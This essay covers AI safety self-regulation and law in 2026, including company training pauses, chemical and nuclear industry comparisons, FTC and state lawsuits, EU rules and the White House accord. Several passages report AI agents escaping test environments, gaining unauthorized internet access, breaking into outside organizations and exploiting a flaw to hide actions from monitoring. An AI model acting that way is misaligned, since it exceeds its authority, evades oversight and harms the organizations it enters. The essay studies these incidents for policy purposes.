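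The chief executives made conditional offers in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, while Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, but said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

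This is roughly what the game predicts. Anthropic acted alone on the step that puts it at little competitive disadvantage. It left slowing down, which could put it at a large disadvantage, to an agreement that nobody has made yet. Such an agreement might also raise antitrust problems, because competitors would be agreeing to delay their products.

### Expensive restraint in 2026

Companies did stop work that year, however, and some of the pauses must have been expensive. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. This was the two-week pause that followed the break-in at Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

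OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Press Trust of India dated that incident to September 20, and OpenAI resumed training on October 1, so the pause lasted at most eleven days. Late in September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

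| Decision | What the company gave up | Pressures at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training, and longer for some large runs | A publicly known victim, and doubts about the security of its own systems |
| Anthropic's August pause | Several weeks of some training and testing | Its own disclosure that Claude models had entered three organizations' systems |
| OpenAI's September pause | Up to eleven days of training its most capable models | A new escape, soon after the first |
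| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned product release | The same scrutiny, and poor results in its own tests |
| Anthropic's refusal to drop limits on military use | Defense business, worth billions by its own estimate | A government that demanded the opposite |

The pauses are consistent with the game because the incidents had changed the payoffs. OpenAI already had a victim, a possible legal liability and reporters asking questions. It also had a selfish reason to stop, since a model that can escape its test environment might damage the company's own systems. In June, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, which showed that the government was willing to intervene. Because all these pressures were present at once, outsiders can't tell which mattered most, or whether OpenAI would have stopped without them.

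Both of OpenAI's training pauses were also short and had the achievable goal of repairing particular weaknesses. The pledge that Anthropic dropped could have required it to stop indefinitely, without any incident to justify the decision to investors.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence of restraint, because the company acted on an internal test whose results it might have kept private. But the decision may have cost it little more than a month of sales, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after the report that it had shelved the earlier model.

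OpenAI used the September pause to strengthen its defenses. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company barred internet access during training and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, so the exercise also helped people outside the company.

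On October 22, METR and Redwood Research described further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Having so many affected parties makes lawsuits and bad publicity more likely, which raises the expected cost of being careless again.

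Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use is the hardest case to explain by money alone. OpenAI supplied the Department of Defense on its own terms, while Anthropic lost business, much like the careful company that earns 1 in the game. Anthropic may have valued its reputation with staff and other customers more than the contracts, or its leaders may have thought the limits were right. It kept two specific limits under heavy pressure in the same month that it dropped its broad pledge to pause. A long pause could have made it fall behind the other leading AI companies, whereas the limits lost it one group of customers.

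### Chemical companies without sanctions

Other dangerous industries have tried to govern themselves for much longer. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later, the main US chemical trade association created a program called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

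The codes resembled today's safety frameworks. They specified which activities companies should carry out but let them set their own targets. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the program's first decade, the association never expelled a member for failing to comply.

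King and Lenox tested whether this had worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used official emissions records, weighted by toxicity, to compare each US chemical plant with others of its size in the same line of business. The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and dirtier than their peers. Between 1990 and 1996, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

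The finding is tentative, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully than nonmembers. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period studied, but King and Lenox found no evidence that the program had made its members improve faster.

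In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Across the whole sample, pollution was falling by about 4% a year.

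The same researchers found that the program did much better on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%, though a second method put the figure at only 0.66 accidents. The difference between accidents and pollution is consistent with the game. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, injures its staff and makes the news, while the neighbors bear most of the harm from a slow release of chemicals. By the same logic, AI companies can be expected to work harder to stop a model from sabotaging their own servers than to stop it from helping a stranger commit fraud.

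The chemical industry responded to the early criticism by modernizing its codes and adding a security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member needed certification by an independent third party. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared accidents at 1,460 plants before and after this change and found no significant average effect. Certification may have added little because companies were already working to avoid accidents. It would be more useful to know whether it reduced pollution, which the earlier program had failed to do.

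### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

US nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its inspectors were visiting all 104 US reactors every 24 months at the time of Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO scores each plant from 1 to 5. It also circulates reports on lessons from accidents and faults, and its members must follow the recommendations in the most serious ones. INPO describes this scoring and reporting in its own chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants.

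If a company doesn't comply, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the company's chief executive, and then with its board. These warnings are hard to ignore because INPO can also share its assessments with the regulator, the NRC. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had done this twice, and in one case the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

Nuclear operators also have a financial reason to care about safety at one another's plants. US law makes them share the cost of a very serious accident at any plant, so in effect they insure one another. They can put pressure on a careless operator through INPO, because a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, according to the commentator Devanney.

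Askell and colleagues note that INPO is generally considered more successful than Responsible Care, and suggest that INPO's link to a regulator may be the reason. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government considered a similar body for offshore drilling. The co-chairman of the government's commission on the spill said any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

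| Condition | Chemicals in the 1990s | US nuclear power | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | About 180 in the association | 26 operators around 2011 | About a dozen |
| One company's accident hurts the rest | Yes, through reputation | Yes, through reputation and shared costs | Yes, through reputation and new rules |
| Routine inspection by outsiders | No | Yes | No, only by invitation |
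| Expert regulator that works with the industry body | No | Yes | No |
| Competition for customers | Strong | Weak | Very strong |

As in the nuclear industry, there are few enough AI companies to make peer inspection practical. About a dozen companies could inspect each other thoroughly, and they already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But they don't share the cost of each other's accidents, and they lack a regulator that would act on an inspector's report. They also compete much harder than nuclear operators did. Many of those operators were local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could share safer procedures without losing customers. An AI company that let a rival's staff inspect its training methods could lose its main advantage, so independent inspectors would probably suit the industry better.

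*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the Tuck School of Business's summary of King's research, draws a similar lesson from many industries. Programs that work usually have impartial checks on compliance and outside pressure, such as campaigns or the threat of regulation, that makes members take the checks seriously. The pauses of 2026 suggest that AI companies respond to outside pressure. The pressure from an incident is temporary, though, because public attention fades.

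### Do safety pledges protect the biggest companies?

Some critics think safety commitments cost the leading companies little and mainly keep smaller rivals out. TNW's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* describes this concern about recent calls for regulation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and political contacts to get through a demanding certification process, which startups and open-source developers lack.

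A purely voluntary pledge can't shut anyone out, because a startup that doesn't sign can still sell its models. But the pledge can benefit its signatories indirectly. King and Lenox describe self-regulation as a possible "smoke screen" that makes careless companies look careful and gives them a defense after an accident. If governments then postpone regulation because the industry seems to be regulating itself, the largest companies gain the most.

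The charge that companies use safety commitments to keep out competitors is stronger when they ask for their pledges to become law. Thomas, who wants an industry body to write binding rules under government supervision, answers that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in compute, so the expense of complying wouldn't keep out any company that could otherwise compete. This is convincing for companies that train such models, but not for a small firm that adapts a downloaded model, if the rules are broad enough to cover it.

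Whether a rule protects incumbents depends heavily on its threshold. A rule that applies only above a very large amount of training compute puts nearly all of the burden on the companies that proposed it, while a license for every developer would put most of it on smaller developers. Anthropic's conduct also fits poorly with the idea that pledges are simply good business for the leading companies. Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its promise to pause, which it would have had no reason to do if the promise had protected it from them.

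## What changes when a commitment can be legally enforced?

When a safety commitment has legal force, an outsider can demand the company's records, take it to court and make it pay for a breach. A promise can gain that force in three ways. Consumer-protection law can punish a company that deceives the public about its practices. A statute can require companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. A regulator can accept compliance with a voluntary code as evidence that a company obeys a binding law. The US laws mostly hold a company to standards it wrote itself, which makes its promises more reliable but not necessarily stricter.

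### When a broken promise becomes deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, doesn't need an AI law to act against a false safety claim. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, deception has three elements:

- The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers.
- Consumers who understood it that way were acting reasonably.
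- It was *material*, meaning that it was likely to affect what they bought or how they used it.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose one company advertises that two outside organizations test every model before release, then releases a model that no outsider has tested. Suppose another repeats the 2023 White House pledge to "work toward information sharing" but shares almost nothing.

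| Element | Outside tests before every release | "Work toward information sharing" |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to mislead | Yes, because the claim is false for this model | Hard to show, since one meeting a year might count |
| Reasonable interpretation | Yes, because the words have one natural meaning | Unclear, since people could expect very different amounts of sharing |
| Material | Probably, since a business might choose a model because of the tests | Doubtful, since few customers would choose a product for this reason |

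The FTC would have a good case against the first company and a poor one against the second, although the second may have done less for safety. Company lawyers know this, so the threat of enforcement gives them a reason to keep pledges vague.

A specific pledge is easier to enforce when it describes what a company does now rather than what it plans to do. A company that sincerely planned to test a model but ran out of time didn't necessarily lie when it made the promise. It would face more legal risk if its website still said it tested its models after it had stopped. Deception law also allows companies to change their policies openly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

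The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order against the practice, often through a settlement, and can seek penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. An AI company might therefore face a large penalty for a false safety claim only if an earlier one had already led to an order.

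### The investigations of 2026

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating the AI industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It is examining possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The investigation also covers METR, which both companies have used to study incidents involving their agents.

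Two weeks later, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By early November, the FTC had not announced formal action against either company or given a date for the testimony.

Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC asked for marketing materials and privacy policies as well as documents on incidents and safeguards. In a deception case, the FTC would need both to compare what a company told customers with what it did. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters in September that companies must answer for harm their chatbots cause, and that records showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their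 own. If he is right, a company will find it harder to present an incident as an unforeseeable act by its model.

On the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states went further and filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws. Most of the allegations concern harm to children and vulnerable users, but the states also claim that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*.

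The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and changes to its safety practices. Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until more safeguards are in place, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports. If a judge granted that request, OpenAI couldn't lift the restrictions by revising its own safety framework.

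California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the break-in at Hugging Face, after subpoenaing the company in late September. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

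OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Those reports may help California, because they document the warnings that staff missed in May and June. The state still has to prove what OpenAI promised and that the company's words were likely to mislead people. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise, so it could succeed even if a court finds OpenAI's assurances too vague to be deceptive.

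Private plaintiffs have also sued. In a San Francisco class action, they accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer-crime law and argue that the company can't use its agents' autonomy as a defense, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### When the law requires a framework

A statute can require a company to publish a safety framework, which laws against deception can't do. California did this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois took the same approach in SB 315. The table compares the California and New York laws with the EU's rules for the most capable models.

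| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million | The same | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Write it, follow it and give it to the European Commission |
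| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside review | Not required, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Not required | Expected under the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
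| Dates | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 |

Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own framework risked little more than embarrassment. California's attorney general can now seek a fine for this without showing that the company misled a customer. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

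An allegation against OpenAI shows how a voluntary commitment can become a legal duty. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers loss of control. If the framework required the missing assessments, OpenAI may have broken California's AI safety law as well as its own commitment. Only the attorney general can seek a fine under that law, so the Midas Project can't take the case to court itself.

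According to CBS News, California's lawsuit relies on older laws rather than SB 53. SB 53 might have been a poor fit for the break-in at Hugging Face. The law requires companies to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody could fall outside all of these.

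California's fine is also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties, which has revenue of $500 million. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005%, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. A company that could gain several weeks on its rivals by skipping an assessment might be willing to pay California's fine, though the legal fees and bad publicity might still deter it.

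### Europe's voluntary code

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, whether or not they sign anything. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act gives little detail on how to do these things. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, provides it.

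The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, a company writes a framework that defines levels of risk, decides in advance which levels it will accept, and gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. Companies made similar promises in Seoul, but under the code a regulator receives the documents.

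A company that follows the code can use it to show the Commission that it complies with the Act. One that doesn't sign has to show this some other way, and can expect more questions. The Commission can still find that a company that signed broke the law.

The code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but the Act still applies to its models. Mistral never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. Under the code, it would have to give the Commission a framework for any model with systemic risk, although the public might see only a summary or nothing.

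The duties took effect in August 2025, but models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. These powers go further than those in California or New York, because the Commission can examine the model as well as the company's documents.

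### The White House accord, line by line

The US government chose another voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text. The accord set no deadlines, but on December 3 the companies and the administration agreed on some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

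| Commitment | What the wording leaves open | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| "Implement robust internal controls" on models in training and in use, to watch for cyber, biological and chemical threats and to prevent hacking | Who decides what is robust, and what a company must do with a dangerous model | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
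| "Empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and to fix problems | Whether the team can overrule the people who want to release a model | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| Work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" | Who chooses and pays the auditor, and how much it can see | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| "Designate an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the controls and receive reports | Whether the committee can stop a release | "Aim to" hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

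The accord improves on the 2023 White House commitments by covering training as well as release, so it addresses the kind of accident that happened in July. It also adds an auditor.

But the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company designed an alarm to sound only after an agent had attacked ten other businesses, the auditor could truthfully report that the alarm worked as intended. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish the findings. The accord also has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high.

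It contains no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA could deal with harmful uses of AI. He didn't mention the FTC, which confirmed its investigation of the industry the next day.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a fairly strong case for the accord. Companies can change their controls as models change, without waiting for new regulations. Auditors may find a flaw before it hurts anyone. After an accident, their records could help a court decide whether the company was reckless or nobody had foreseen the problem. Because the promises are public, the FTC could act against a company that breaks them.

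The last argument is stronger for some of the promises than for others. If a company told customers in January that an outside auditor monitors its models, but had hired nobody, the FTC could act on a specific false statement. It would find it much harder to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust". The December dates therefore help, because investigators could establish whether a company had kept two of the commitments by then. The deadline for the board committee is weaker, since the companies promised only to "aim" for it.

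Cato itself sees gaps in the accord. A new company that hasn't signed has no obligations under it, though courts might eventually treat it as the standard of care for the whole industry. Smaller developers had no say in it. The accord also doesn't settle whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution, or what sanctions the government may impose. Cato worries that this gives the executive branch too much freedom, and cites the government's dispute with Anthropic over military use. The government could punish a company drastically for breaking a vague promise and ignore the breach of a clear one.

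Others think self-policing can't work. Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the race among developers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start, and its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The government has since asked for more than the accord contains. A federal task force that Ferguson co-chairs ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae. On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

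### Who checks the auditors?

Under the accord, companies choose their own auditors. Cato counts this as an advantage because government licensing could be slow and shut out good auditors. But an auditor who wants to be rehired may be too lenient with the company.

Companies choose their own financial auditors, but after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a separate board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. This precedent supports letting AI companies choose their auditors only if someone independent checks the auditors' work.

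California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. The original version of SB 813, another California bill, would have let the state designate private organizations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defense in some lawsuits over harm those models caused. That defense would have given companies a financial reason to submit to inspection, but a lenient certifier could have protected a careless developer from lawsuits by people its model harmed.

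### Can Washington override the states?

The state laws may not remain in their present form. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call *preemption*. The technology industry has sought a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, because companies would prefer one set of rules to fifty.

Congress has so far resisted blocking state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

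In July 2026, the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order or policy statement can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration would have to persuade a court that federal law overrides it.

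Political pressure has worked faster. Utah's HB 286 would have required developers above 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in revenue to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it considered the bill "unfixable", and the bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

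The main bill in Congress is now the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their earlier draft would have preempted state laws for three years. The July bill covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of laws like SB 53.

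On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would let more protective state laws stand and override only weaker ones. Lawyers call this *floor preemption*. If, hypothetically, the federal law gave companies ten days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but the federal law would override California's 15-day deadline. Somebody would still have to decide which law is more protective when one has a shorter deadline and the other has larger fines.

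The outline also improves the bill's chances with Democrats, who won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audit and disclosure duties for companies that use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, so he may veto the bill even if Congress passes it.

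The case for a single standard is strongest where state laws conflict. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the information they can use to do so. He also warned about costs for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That concern matters little for a law that applies only above 10^26 operations, because no small business can afford that much computing.

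At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, argued that states can try different approaches while Congress does nothing. He accepted a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposed a three-year freeze, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". EPIC's Alan Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. That would give companies one high standard and leave states fewer reasons to add their own rules.

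Some of the companies that would have to comply also want stricter rules. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that on November 30 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic separately repeated their calls for stricter rules and cited their own voluntary pauses. This is consistent with the prisoner's dilemma, since a company that wants to be careful gains if the law makes its rivals careful too.

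### What legal force doesn't solve

SB 53 makes a company follow its own framework, but the company sets the thresholds and can lower them if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A developer with demanding thresholds therefore takes on more legal risk than one with lax thresholds, which gives companies a reason to set lax ones. Lawmakers could correct this by setting a minimum standard, but they would have to define dangerous abilities that even Anthropic says it can't yet tie to particular tests. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, has proposed letting the government halt the deployment of any model whose risks are catastrophic. This would avoid a fixed definition, but officials would have to recognize such a model in time.

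Few people outside the leading companies know how to test a frontier model, and regulators, auditors and companies all want to hire them. The six companies that signed the accord gave themselves four weeks in December to engage outside auditors. METR is an obvious candidate, but it depends on these companies' cooperation and is part of the FTC's investigation. The same few specialists could end up advising a company on its safeguards, auditing those safeguards and helping the government write the rules. Training more auditors will take years, and inexperienced auditors may approve whatever a company presents.

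**Companies abroad.** California can sue a foreign developer that does business there, and the European Commission can order a model off the EU market. Neither can easily inspect a laboratory in China or collect a fine from a company with no local office or assets. An order also can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. US export rules may limit a foreign company's access to chips, but those limits don't depend on its safety record.
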